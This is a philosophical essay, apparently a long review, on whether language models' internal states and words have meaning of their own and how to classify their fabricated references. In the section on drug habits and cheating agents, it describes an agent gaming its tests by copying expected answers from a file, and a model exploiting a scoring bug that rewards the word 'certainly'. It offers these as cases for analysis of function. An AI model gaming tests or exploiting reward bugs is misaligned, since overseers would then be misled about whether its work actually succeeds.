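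If the argument succeeds, language models have intrinsic but not original content. A model's states would be about uranium whether or not anyone interpreted them, but this would depend on people having written about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this dependence. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, similarly allows that language models may refer to things, but only in a derivative way that depends on human language.

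### One answer and two kinds of training

A small calculation shows what the different stages of training reward. Suppose a network has to complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and considers only two answers. It gives Canberra, the right one, a probability of 60% and Sydney 40%. It computes a score for each answer, and each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score. Real training changes the parameters that produce the scores, but for simplicity, suppose it changes the scores directly.

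In pretraining, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next word. Suppose the next page of training text wrongly says "Sydney". The loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. Gradient descent now makes two changes, with a step size of 0.1:

- Sydney's score goes up by the step size times one minus Sydney's probability: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06.
- Canberra's score goes down by the step size times Canberra's probability: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

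The odds in favour of Canberra fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*^(−0.12), or about 1.33. Canberra's probability is now 57% and Sydney's is 43%. If the same page came up again, the loss would be only 0.85. The network now predicts this page better, but it is less likely to give the correct answer, Canberra.

Most pages name the right capital, so other updates will raise the probability of Canberra. Suppose that 80% of pages say Canberra, 20% say Sydney, and the network can't predict which a given page will say. Its average loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when it gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 20%. If it gave Canberra 99% and Sydney 1%, its average loss would be 0.93, so pretraining would penalise it for giving the correct answer such a high probability. If the network can distinguish an atlas from a careless blog post, its loss is lowest when it predicts what each writer will say.

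If the network starts again from 60% and 40% and itself answers "Sydney", a rater gives the answer a reward of +1 or −1. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm makes the same changes as before, multiplied by the reward. A rater who knows the capital gives −1, so Sydney's score falls by 0.06 and Canberra's rises by 0.06. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital gives +1, and the update is identical to the one from the mistaken page.

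| What happens in training | Probability of Canberra afterwards | Probability of Sydney afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A page says "Sydney" | 57% | 43% |
| The network answers "Sydney" and a well-informed rater gives −1 | 63% | 37% |
| The network answers "Sydney" and a mistaken rater gives +1 | 57% | 43% |
| The network answers "Sydney" and a program with a correct answer key gives −1 | 63% | 37% |

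Preference tuning compares two answers instead of scoring one, but it has the same weakness. If the rater prefers "Sydney", the update makes "Sydney" more likely. In all these cases, the fact that Canberra is the capital affects the network only through what someone wrote or how someone scored the answer.

### Words, beliefs or facts

These results support the conclusion of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. It argues that a pretrained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a model's indirect causal links with the world are not unusual, and the difficulty is whether training can give the model functions that concern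 particular things in the world, and not just words.

Williams thinks that fine-tuning can give a network functions of its own. When raters reject answers because they are false, their falsehood helps explain why the model stops giving them. Williams compares this to a frog's habit of snapping at small black things. The habit lasted because those things were usually flies, so its function is to catch flies. One might likewise say that a model's answers earned approval because they were usually true, so the model's function is to give true answers.

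However, a frog gets no nourishment from a black speck that isn't a fly, whereas a model gets its full reward for a false answer that the rater believes. In this respect, approval corresponds to the fly, and truth does not. Shea's definition also favours approval, since it requires an outcome to contribute *directly* to stabilising the behaviour. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help stabilise the reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. A true answer affects training only through the rater's approval.

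A pupil whose teacher marks geography tests learns about capitals, not about the teacher's beliefs, and one might object that the same is true of a trained network. On Millikan's theory, however, the pupil learns about capitals because of existing mechanisms whose function is to form true beliefs. A network has no such mechanisms before training begins, so the comparison is circular.

The answer probably depends on the subject. Where raters look things up and make different mistakes, a model may best earn their approval by keeping track of the facts. Training then gives no reason to choose between "what is true" and "what raters believe", much as the training of Stich's rat couldn't separate the light from the food. Where raters share a misconception, training rewards the false answers they approve of. The ICML paper's conclusion is strongest in these cases and weakest for models that learn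 by writing programs that a computer runs, because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

The paper's claim about pretraining also needs more support. Williams argues that the task of a whole model doesn't determine what its parts represent. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread and nobody retrains the model. Answering "Warsaw" is still a success for a model whose task is to predict text, since most people would write it, but a failure for a model trained with feedback to answer truthfully. Even so, the text-predicting model might use a representation of real geography as a step towards its predictions. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true capital and then change it to a wrong answer.

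Whether it does so depends on how the network works. Williams argues that even if relations among a model's internal states mirror relations in the world, the states represent the world only if the model exploits this structural correspondence. This means that the model's processing must respond to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world.

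There is some evidence that models meet the first requirement. In an experiment that Williams describes, Merullo and colleagues found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector to its internal state. When they added the same vector as the model was about to name another country, the model often named that country's capital instead, though the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

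To test the second requirement, Williams proposes using countries whose capital is not the city that people mention most. For instance, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers would adjust a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the patterns in text, and see which change improved its performance more. Better performance means more probable text for a purely pretrained model and more accurate answers for a model trained to be truthful.

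In a similar experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed two pretrained models' internal states away from the real coordinates of cities, and the models became worse at identifying which country each city was in. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers by truth rather than probability, and didn't test whether patterns in text could explain the result. So it is still unclear whether the models were using real geography, and the claim that pretrained states represent only word statistics is also unproven.

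### Whose function a trained function is

Even if training makes a network's states represent facts, engineers chose the training, so one may suspect that the resulting functions are the engineers' rather than the network's own. Millikan's definition of derived functions supports this suspicion. The engineers intend the training process to bring about true answers by producing a suitable network, so the network has the derived function of giving true answers.

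On Shea's account, the network may also have the same function because feedback stabilised true answers. An engineer's purpose is part of what gives a fuel gauge its function, but it helps to give a network its learned functions only by causing the feedback. If the first fuel gauge had been built for a different purpose, it would have had a different function. But suppose a careless engineer means to train a model to write jokes and starts the wrong training program, which rewards correct capitals. The feedback shapes the network just as it would have done if the engineer had intended it.

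The case for borrowed content assumes that a thing has its functions *only* because someone else represented their purpose. This assumption is hard to test in normal training, because the engineers intend the same outcome that the feedback rewards, but easier to test when the feedback rewards something nobody had in mind.

Suppose an unnoticed bug in the scoring program gives extra marks to any answer containing the word "certainly", and the network learns to use the word as often as it can. The engineers wanted good answers and never thought about this word, so no one represented the purpose it now serves. But the network uses the word because doing so systematically raised its score. By Shea's definition, using the word can therefore be one of the network's functions, and this function doesn't derive from anyone's thoughts. The result is small, because a state that helps the network fit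 "certainly" into a sentence represents very little about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, suggest that the contents of such systems may be partly or wholly "alien", because models may track whatever matters for reward without dividing up the world as people do.

### Drug habits and agents that cheat

Philosophers disagree about a similar case in animals. When an animal's behaviour leads to something biologically rewarding, such as food, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the neural connections that produced the behaviour. Nicotine, alcohol and amphetamines cause dopamine release without any such reward, so they strengthen the connections that lead to taking the drug.

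Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, argue that these connections acquire the function of making the animal seek the drug, because they were strengthened for that effect. They think Millikan's derived functions can't account for this, since the conditioning system isn't working in its normal way. Roloff replies that derived functions require only an approximately Normal origin. Dopamine strengthens the connections as it always does, and only the cause of its release is unusual, so the connections do have derived functions. Since the system that produces them evolved to secure biological rewards, their function is presumably to secure such rewards, which a drug habit fails to do.

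Roloff doesn't deny that the connections might also have the function that Garson and Papineau describe. But the two functions set different standards, so a smoker who finds a cigarette succeeds by one and fails by the other.

AI agents that cheat raise the same question. Suppose engineers train an agent to write programs and reward it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The agent finds a file of expected answers and writes a program that prints them. The program passes, so the agent becomes more likely to do this again. After many such episodes, the agent has an internal state that responds to answer files and reliably leads it to copy from them. On Garson and Papineau's approach, the state may now have the function of finding answers to copy. On Roloff's approach, the state's function derives from the training process's function, which was to produce working programs, so copying is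 a failure.

The choice matters more for the agent than for the smoker. Natural selection produced the conditioning system, so both of the smoker's functions are independent of anyone's purposes. The engineers gave the training process its function, so if the agent has only derived functions, they all come from the engineers. If reinforcement can also give the agent functions directly, some of its functions do not come from the engineers and may conflict with what they wanted.

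Garson and Papineau's approach isn't easy to apply to networks, because it requires some things to outlast their rivals. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to a network's parameters rather than keeping some and discarding others, so it isn't obvious what the rivals are. Roloff thinks that even in the brain it is hard to identify a definite population in which selection takes place. Shea's account avoids this problem, since it requires only that feedback made the agent more likely to produce the outcome.

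Even on Shea's account, an agent that often cheats may not have cheating as one of its functions. It might cheat because training rewarded cheating, but it might also be imitating something in its pretraining text or have misunderstood the task. To find out, one would have to check in the training records whether cheating had earned rewards and become more frequent as a result.

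## Whose meaning a language model's words carry

When a chatbot answers "Canberra", both a pattern of activity inside the network and the word on the screen might be about Australia's capital. Training may give the pattern content, but the word's meaning is a separate matter, because words can mean something even when whatever produced them means nothing by them. A printer can print a true sentence about Canberra, though nobody thinks the printer believes it, and a parrot can repeat the sentence without having any thoughts about Australia.

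In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green distinguishes linguistic meaning, what words conventionally mean in a community, from speaker meaning, what someone is trying to get across. Suppose someone who knows some Swahili grammar but not these words says "Mbwa anabweka". The sentence means that the dog barks, and it can be true even if the speaker has no idea what it means. But if dust settles on a counter in the shape of the same letters, Green thinks there are no words there, because grammar had nothing to do with how the dust fell.

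Emily Bender and her colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", argued that a model's text has no meaning because it is produced without any intention to communicate. Green replies that the lack of intention rules out speaker meaning but not linguistic meaning. If a model's text is like the Swahili sentence rather than the dust, something must explain the difference. Some philosophers have proposed the training texts, the public language or the designers' intentions, while others think that nothing does and that the text is meaningless.

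### Names passed on through the training texts

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch applies Saul Kripke's account of names to language models. On this account, parents name a baby and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived for years on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. This is all she has heard about him, and it is false, but when she repeats it she is still talking about Obama. She can do so because a chain of speakers connects her with him, even though she knows nothing that picks him out.

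Kripke added that whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't refer to the emperor when calling the aardvark. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, so they seem unable to meet this condition. But Koch argues that the intention matters only because it keeps later uses of a name consistent with earlier ones, and that pretraining can do this too, by making a model use words as people used them in its training texts. The chain therefore runs from Obama, through the people who wrote about him, to the name in the model's answer.

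Green doubts Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as their training texts. Some texts record a person looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or apologising, or giving a warning. A model that has only processed text can't see the ball, and Koch doesn't claim that it can apologise. These differences are real, but Koch needs only the narrower claim that "Obama" still names the same man when a model uses it. Green's objection that the argument covers too few words is harder to answer. Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds of things, but that doesn't cover words like "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by naming something.

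Green's alternative covers every type of word. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a particular language, following its grammar. The Swahili speaker performs a phatic act, unlike the dust. Green argues that language models also perform phatic acts, because they are sensitive to grammar, and that their words have their usual linguistic meaning.

However, sensitivity to grammar can't give the words their meaning. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod imagines a model that learns from texts in an invented language whose words stand for nothing. The model would probably continue such texts very well, but its grammatical output would be meaningless. "Mbwa" refers to dogs because of how Swahili speakers use it. So Green's argument may explain why a model's output counts as Swahili or English, but the meaning has to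 come from the language.

### Words with functions of their own

Grindrod gives two accounts of how a model could draw on the meaning of a public language. One comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that each name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. People who can meet the bearer are producers, who add to this information, and everyone else is a consumer. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use, because training has stored the associated information in them. Their words are meaningful, but only because other users of the language have dealt with the things themselves.

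On the other account, Millikan's, words have functions because of what earlier copies of them did. Speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in the same way, because both benefit. The function of a statement, for example, is to give the hearer a true belief. An utterance gets its function from what it was copied from, whatever the speaker has in mind, just as the child who mispronounced "sin" was still saying "sin". An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't copied anything. But a model produces a word because of how people have used it, and they used it that way because of its function. Grindrod concludes that the word keeps its function, and so its meaning, when a model produces it.

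On this account, a model's words could be meaningful even if the model had no function. But some words have more than one ancestry. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and something must determine which word a model has produced. Evans thought the speaker's intention does this. Grindrod suggests that the text that follows might do it instead, for example if the next sentence mentions fishing. Words such as "that" are harder to explain, because theories that don't rely on intentions often appeal to pointing or tone of voice, which a model's text lacks.

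### The designers' intentions

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that training doesn't connect a model with what its texts are about, because training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which. Similarly, a count of how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would be the same whether or not the books expressed thoughts. Wheeler supports this description partly with ChatGPT's answers about how it works, but these are weak evidence because they only repeat what people have published about such systems.

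Even if the description is accurate, it doesn't show that the chain breaks. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a photocopier responds to ink, not meaning. When it copies a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy still refers to him.

Wheeler thinks that a model's words get their meaning from its designers' intentions. In one example, a father and son both called Samuel share an email account, and a bank's computer sends it a "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name still refers to one of them because of the general intentions of the people who run the system. Similarly, a thermostat's reading of "70.3 F" can be true because people designed the thermostat to give true readings. Wheeler argues that ChatGPT's designers meant it to give true and relevant answers, that this is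 its proper function in Millikan's sense, and that its answers are therefore true or false.

The derived proper function account makes the meaning of a model's words depend on its designers' intentions. This seems wrong, even though those intentions determine what the system is for. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another program, while Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only Team B's copy could produce meaningful text. Or suppose a company trains a model to invent lies for a party game, and it prints "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The designers wanted a falsehood and got one, but the sentence is false only because its words have their ordinary meaning.

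Wheeler also considers a case in which particles come together by chance to form a computer running an exact duplicate of ChatGPT. Like Swampman, the duplicate has no history, and Wheeler holds that it wouldn't be stating truths. But the duplicate lacks both designers and training texts, so the case doesn't show which of them matters.

A better test keeps the training texts but removes the intention to train a model. Suppose a software fault starts a training program that nobody meant to run, and the program trains a network on an encyclopedia. On Koch's and Grindrod's accounts, the network's sentences are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald's remarks about photocopiers suggest that this is right. If a page that mentions Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make them. Wheeler agrees with Koch that a model's words depend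 on people having written the training texts, but disagrees about how.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that none of these sources is enough. They argue as follows:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions.
2. Language models don't have such intentions.
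3. So the outputs of language models are meaningless.

They defend the first step with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement seems false, even though her listeners could easily interpret it in a way that makes it true, so her intention must determine which kind of bat she meant. They argue that a speaker's intention even determines which variety of English they are speaking, since a "boot" is footwear in Canada but can also be part of a car in Britain. More generally, they argue that any string of marks could mean anything under some convention, so the producer's intentions are needed to select one.

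Sita has such an intention if a thought about the mammal leads her to say "bat", even if she isn't conscious of the intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model plays this role. The model converts text into numbered pieces, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Training teaches the model only to predict which pieces come next.

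But "bat" has the same vector only when processing begins. Grindrod explains that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, then repeatedly adjusts each word's vector to reflect the surrounding words. The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. If the vector in the cave text leads the model to write "bat", it plays something like the role of Sita's thought. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the adjusted vector is also only a list of numbers, which people could interpret in many ways. But then their argument depends on whether a network's internal states have content, which is a separate dispute.

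The first step also looks too strong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that if Sita merely overhears the remark and reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her words mean whatever the original speaker meant, even if she doesn't know which kind of bat that was. So words can get their meaning from somebody else's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that Sita defers to one speaker, whereas a model has learned from many people who used "bat" in different ways. This may make some of a model's words ambiguous, but ambiguous words still have meaning. Green gives the example of "Aristotle", which is ambiguous unless the surrounding text connects it with either the philosopher or the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis.

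Chatbots can still be useful even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. Both accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs, much as people can learn from smoke that there is a fire.

### The library and the new name

Lederman and Mahowald propose a test of whether a model's words inherit all their meaning from people. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already thought. Lederman and Mahowald develop this into a view they call bibliotechnism, on which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If a model is like a library, any meaning in its output must come from people, whereas a librarian can also mean things herself.

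New sentences are compatible with the comparison. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare and replaces his name with another, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program copied the name and preserved the sentence's structure. If a program instead picks single words at random, the words still refer, but any sentence they happen to form means no more than one the wind has traced in sand.

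Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model resembles the name-swapping program. Its output is intelligible because the texts it was trained on were intelligible. If it had been trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit both the meanings of its words and the way they fit together.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no training text used it for him. The problem is harder still if a model draws a new picture with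 keyboard characters and names its parts, since those parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

There are several possible explanations of how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre:

- Human feedback during training might connect the model's words with people's purposes. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do the task well enough.
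- The designers might have had a general intention that covers new names. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought of, because its maker intended every reading to stand for the corresponding temperature. The case of Teams A and B counts against this explanation.
- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But suppose that a program feeds random strings to the model, and one of them happens to be this prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think that the name would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything.
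- Readers might supply the meaning. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggested in 2021 that what a text means depends on what someone could come to know by reading it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for bibliotechnists, but object that it proves too much. If a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak wouldn't be an English word.
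- The model might have introduced the name by description, which Koch thinks is possible in principle. "Marion Starlight" would then stand for whoever did the things in the text, and the words of the description would inherit their meanings in the usual way. On the standard theory, however, introducing a name requires an intention.
- The model might have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. On a view called interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald associate with Dennett, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well. An explanation does well if it is accurate, covers many situations and is easy to use. Lederman and Mahowald think there is a good case that some models pass this test, whether or not they are conscious.

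One can also deny that the name refers to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for this, but it means treating one word as empty in a text that otherwise seems meaningful. They conclude that the example is some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

A mistake in the text would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model had added that Marion Starlight was born in Paris. Robespierre was born in Arras, so if the name stands for whoever fits the whole description, it would stand for nobody. It seems more natural to say that the model got a fact about Robespierre wrong. If so, something other than the description must connect the name with him.

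An obvious candidate is an internal state that the model acquired by training on texts about Robespierre and now uses to select facts about him. The new name would then get its reference from those texts through that state. This wouldn't require an intention, so it weakens the evidence that models have intentions. But it also weakens the comparison with a library, which has no such state.

### What borrowed words imply about the system

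Many people accept that a model's words are meaningful but conclude that the model has only derived intentionality, on the grounds that its states get their meaning from English words, which get theirs from people. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires of its own. They reply that the same reasoning would apply to human beings.

Cappelen and Dever give the example of Alex, who believes that quarks come in three colours. She thinks this in a sentence whose meaning was settled before she learned it, and she couldn't have had the thought without learning that part of the language. The content of her belief therefore looks derived, yet she certainly has the belief. They make a similar point about her perceptual beliefs, whose content comes partly from the evolution of her senses and so also originates outside her.

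Someone might insist that Alex's belief has intrinsic intentionality all the same. Cappelen and Dever consider four possible reasons and argue that each applies equally to ChatGPT:

- Alex's words have the right connections with quarks through other speakers. So do ChatGPT's.
- Alex's belief has intrinsic intentionality simply because it is a belief. Then ChatGPT's beliefs have it too.
- It is up to Alex what to believe, and language only helps her to express it. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to think that ChatGPT decides what to believe any less than people do.
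- Alex could use the same words to mean something else. ChatGPT can do this when someone asks it to.

They conclude that the case for intrinsic intentionality is as strong for language models as it is for people.

The quark example shows that a thinker can get words from other people and still have thoughts of its own, but not that Alex and ChatGPT are alike. The second and third reasons support the case for ChatGPT only if it has beliefs, which a sceptic doubts. On Millikan's theory, Alex's own belief-forming mechanisms give her belief its function, as with the pupil who learns the capital of France from a teacher.

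The point about evolution is even weaker. Cappelen and Dever count content as derived if it originates outside whoever has it. But, as with Dennett's argument about genes, natural selection has no content for Alex to inherit.

If a model's words inherit their meaning, that isn't evidence for or against the model having content of its own. A sentence about quarks borrows its meaning from English whether a printer or Alex produces it, but only Alex has a thought about quarks. Finding out which of them a language model resembles requires examining how its internal states work and where their functions came from. An invented name such as "Marion Starlight" is more revealing than an ordinary sentence, because the model can't have copied the name's reference along with the word.

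## Whether a language model's falsehood is misrepresentation, malfunction or bullshit

Early versions of ChatGPT often made up references. In 2023 a lawyer used it to prepare a brief, then discovered that most of the cases cited weren't real. When researchers asked it to support its claims about biology, it listed five nonexistent papers, with index numbers that belonged to unrelated papers. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater describe both incidents in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) and argue that everything ChatGPT writes, true or false, is bullshit in a philosophical sense. Other people call such falsehoods errors, breakdowns, lies or hallucinations. These words imply different things about what the system is for and what happens inside it.

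Suppose a student asks a chatbot for research on how octopuses sleep, and it recommends a paper that doesn't exist, "Sleep in Captive Octopuses" (Harrow and Linde, 2011).

### Five diagnoses

The student could have got the same false reference from a library in several ways:

- **Misrepresentation.** The librarian mixes up two real papers and sincerely believes that Harrow and Linde wrote this one.
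- **Malfunction.** A damaged disk scrambles two entries in the library's catalogue. The catalogue fails to do its job because it is defective.
- **Failure in unfavourable conditions.** The catalogue works perfectly, but someone has entered a forged record. Similarly, a coffee machine without coffee isn't broken, but lacks something it needs.
- **Lying.** The librarian knows that there is no such paper and wants the student to believe that there is. On the traditional definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe.
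- **Bullshit.** The librarian wants to seem well read and names the first title that sounds right, without caring whether it exists.

More than one of these labels can apply to the same reference. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between a state or sign and the world. Malfunction and unfavourable conditions explain why a device fails, while lying and bullshit depend on the speaker's attitude. The scrambled catalogue entry is a misrepresentation caused by a malfunction, and the forged record leads to a misrepresentation without one. The lying librarian's words misrepresent what has been written about octopuses, although the librarian's beliefs don't. If a bluffing librarian happened to name a real paper, the reference would be bullshit without being false.

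### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a philosophical term in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A typical bullshitter is a student who hasn't done the reading but tries to sound knowledgeable in class. In *Output first*, Wyatt sums up Frankfurt's view in two conditions: the bullshitter asserts something without caring whether it is true, and intends to deceive the audience about this indifference.

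The student in the seminar may not be hiding any fact about the book. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's claim that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". Liars have to pay attention to the truth to conceal it, but bullshitters ignore it. Frankfurt concluded that lying and bullshitting are incompatible, and that bullshit is the greater enemy of the truth. Other philosophers have since offered counterexamples to each part of this account.

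Some of Frankfurt's examples don't seem to involve deception. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that she was trying to deceive him about how much she knew of dogs' feelings. They also doubt that cigarette advertisers who portray smokers as brave cowboys are pretending to believe that portrayal.

### The argument of Hicks, Humphries and Slater

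Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Both require indifference to the truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and soft bullshit occurs without that intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
2. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether what it writes is true.
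3. If it has intentions, they match what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that people can't distinguish from human writing. Conveying truths is no part of this, so ChatGPT is again indifferent.
4. So its output is soft bullshit, even when it is true.

Step 3 relies on a premise about what ChatGPT is for. Step 2 also needs a claim about its function, though less obviously, because lacking intentions isn't enough to make something a bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree that rocks, which have no intentions either, aren't bullshitters. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, looks as if it is making statements, and has a design that makes its text convincing.

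Their more tentative argument for hard bullshit appeals to ChatGPT's main function, which they say is to imitate human speech and so to seem like something with beliefs and aims. They compare its training to artificial selection and note that naturalistic philosophers of mind have long connected functions of this sort with intentionality. If its function amounts to an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead people about what they are talking to. However, as Neon Vagabond's *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary* points out, developers train most chatbots to insist that they aren't human.

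Hicks, Humphries and Slater support their premise mainly by pointing out that the model works by predicting likely words. But we can't tell what a device is for from a description of how it works. A fuel gauge works by responding to the current in a wire, but its job is to show the fuel level. To find out what a chatbot is for, we have to look at what its makers wanted and what its training rewarded.

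*Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Bachelor, maintains that all of a language model's output is bullshit because the model takes no interest in anything. It rejects the objection that models would hardly support such a valuable industry if they weren't reliable. But a fuel gauge takes no interest in petrol, and its readings aren't bullshit. A chatbot's makers presumably wanted true answers, and if makers' purposes can give a gauge the job of showing the fuel level, they can also give a chatbot the job of answering truthfully.

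### Whether indifference requires a mind

One objection to calling a language model's falsehoods bullshit is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Gunkel and Coghlan argued in 2025, according to Wyatt, that the comparison with human bullshitters is misleading because a human who doesn't care whether a statement is true is still capable of caring.

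Hicks, Humphries and Slater's reply about the rock doesn't fully answer this. Neon Vagabond gives the example of a Ouija board, which people built to spell out messages seemingly on its own. It would be odd to call the board indifferent to the truth, although the person running the séance may well be.

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter" whenever a process generates assertions and is rewarded for how convincing they are, whether or not they are accurate. This definition makes it possible to call a model's output bullshit without attributing attitudes to the model. The definition excludes fuel gauges, since nobody rewards a gauge for seeming accurate, and can be checked against a model's training. But it gives up part of Frankfurt's criticism, which was aimed at people who ought to respect the truth and don't.

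Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, thinks that bullshit also requires an ulterior motive. Someone rehearsing a play is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. This example is weaker than it looks, because an actor isn't offering the lines as information, whereas the chatbot's reference has the form of an answer to the student's factual question.

### Whether training for correctness makes a difference

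Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that a model which predicts text will often be right, since people write more truths than falsehoods. They say this is compatible with bullshit, because bluffers also say many true things to be convincing. Routledge replies that a compass responds only to the earth's magnetic field but helps us find geographic north. Similarly, the most likely next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true.

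A device such as a compass can track something indirectly, but a successful bluffer may also track the truth indirectly. Whether a system is bluffing therefore depends on whether accuracy helps to explain its behaviour. People make compasses because they point north, whereas a bluffer would be just as happy with a convincing falsehood.

Training can make accuracy part of the explanation for a model's outputs. Neon Vagabond points out that developers now reward models for correct mathematics and working code. Gunkel and Coghlan similarly object that models tuned for correctness seem to track the truth. The premise that a model's only job is to sound human is therefore false, at least in mathematics and coding.

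This doesn't settle the octopus case. A model may have been trained in arithmetic by an automatic checker and in giving references by people who never looked them up. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also doubted that connecting a chatbot to a database would help, because they thought it would use the database only to sound more convincing. Their objection is less plausible if developers reward only references that match a catalogue entry.

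In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) thinks that earlier critics don't fully answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. Routledge uses Larry Wright's account of function and Houkes and Vermaas's theory of use plans to distinguish several views of what a language model's function could be.

Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to ignore the process and judge the output. Wyatt develops this approach into a definition. If someone or something offers an assertion as a contribution to an inquiry, the assertion is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. A list of five articles that don't exist is therefore bullshit, but a chatbot's comments that help a philosopher improve a draft are not. The definition fits ordinary complaints about chatbots and avoids implausibly counting every helpful answer as bullshit. But it can't distinguish an honest mistake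 from a bluff, because the sincere librarian's false reference doesn't further the student's inquiry either and so would also be bullshit.

### The fabricated reference under four functions

The table classifies the octopus reference under four views of what the model is for. In every row, the printed sentence is false as a sentence of English, if a model's words keep their usual meaning.

| Function | Has the model failed? | Misrepresentation | Malfunction or unfavourable conditions | Lie or bullshit |
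|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | No, if the reference is a likely continuation | Not in the model's estimates of the text | Neither | Soft bullshit, by Hicks, Humphries and Slater's definition |
| Pleasing raters | No, if raters would approve of it | Not about what raters like | Neither | Bullshit, by DeVilling's definition |
| Answering truthfully, as the designers intend | Yes | Yes, in the answer | Depends on the cause | Neither follows from this function |
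| Carrying information the model itself uses | Yes, if an internal state wrongly marks the paper as real | Yes, in that state | Depends on the cause | Neither, if the answer follows the state |

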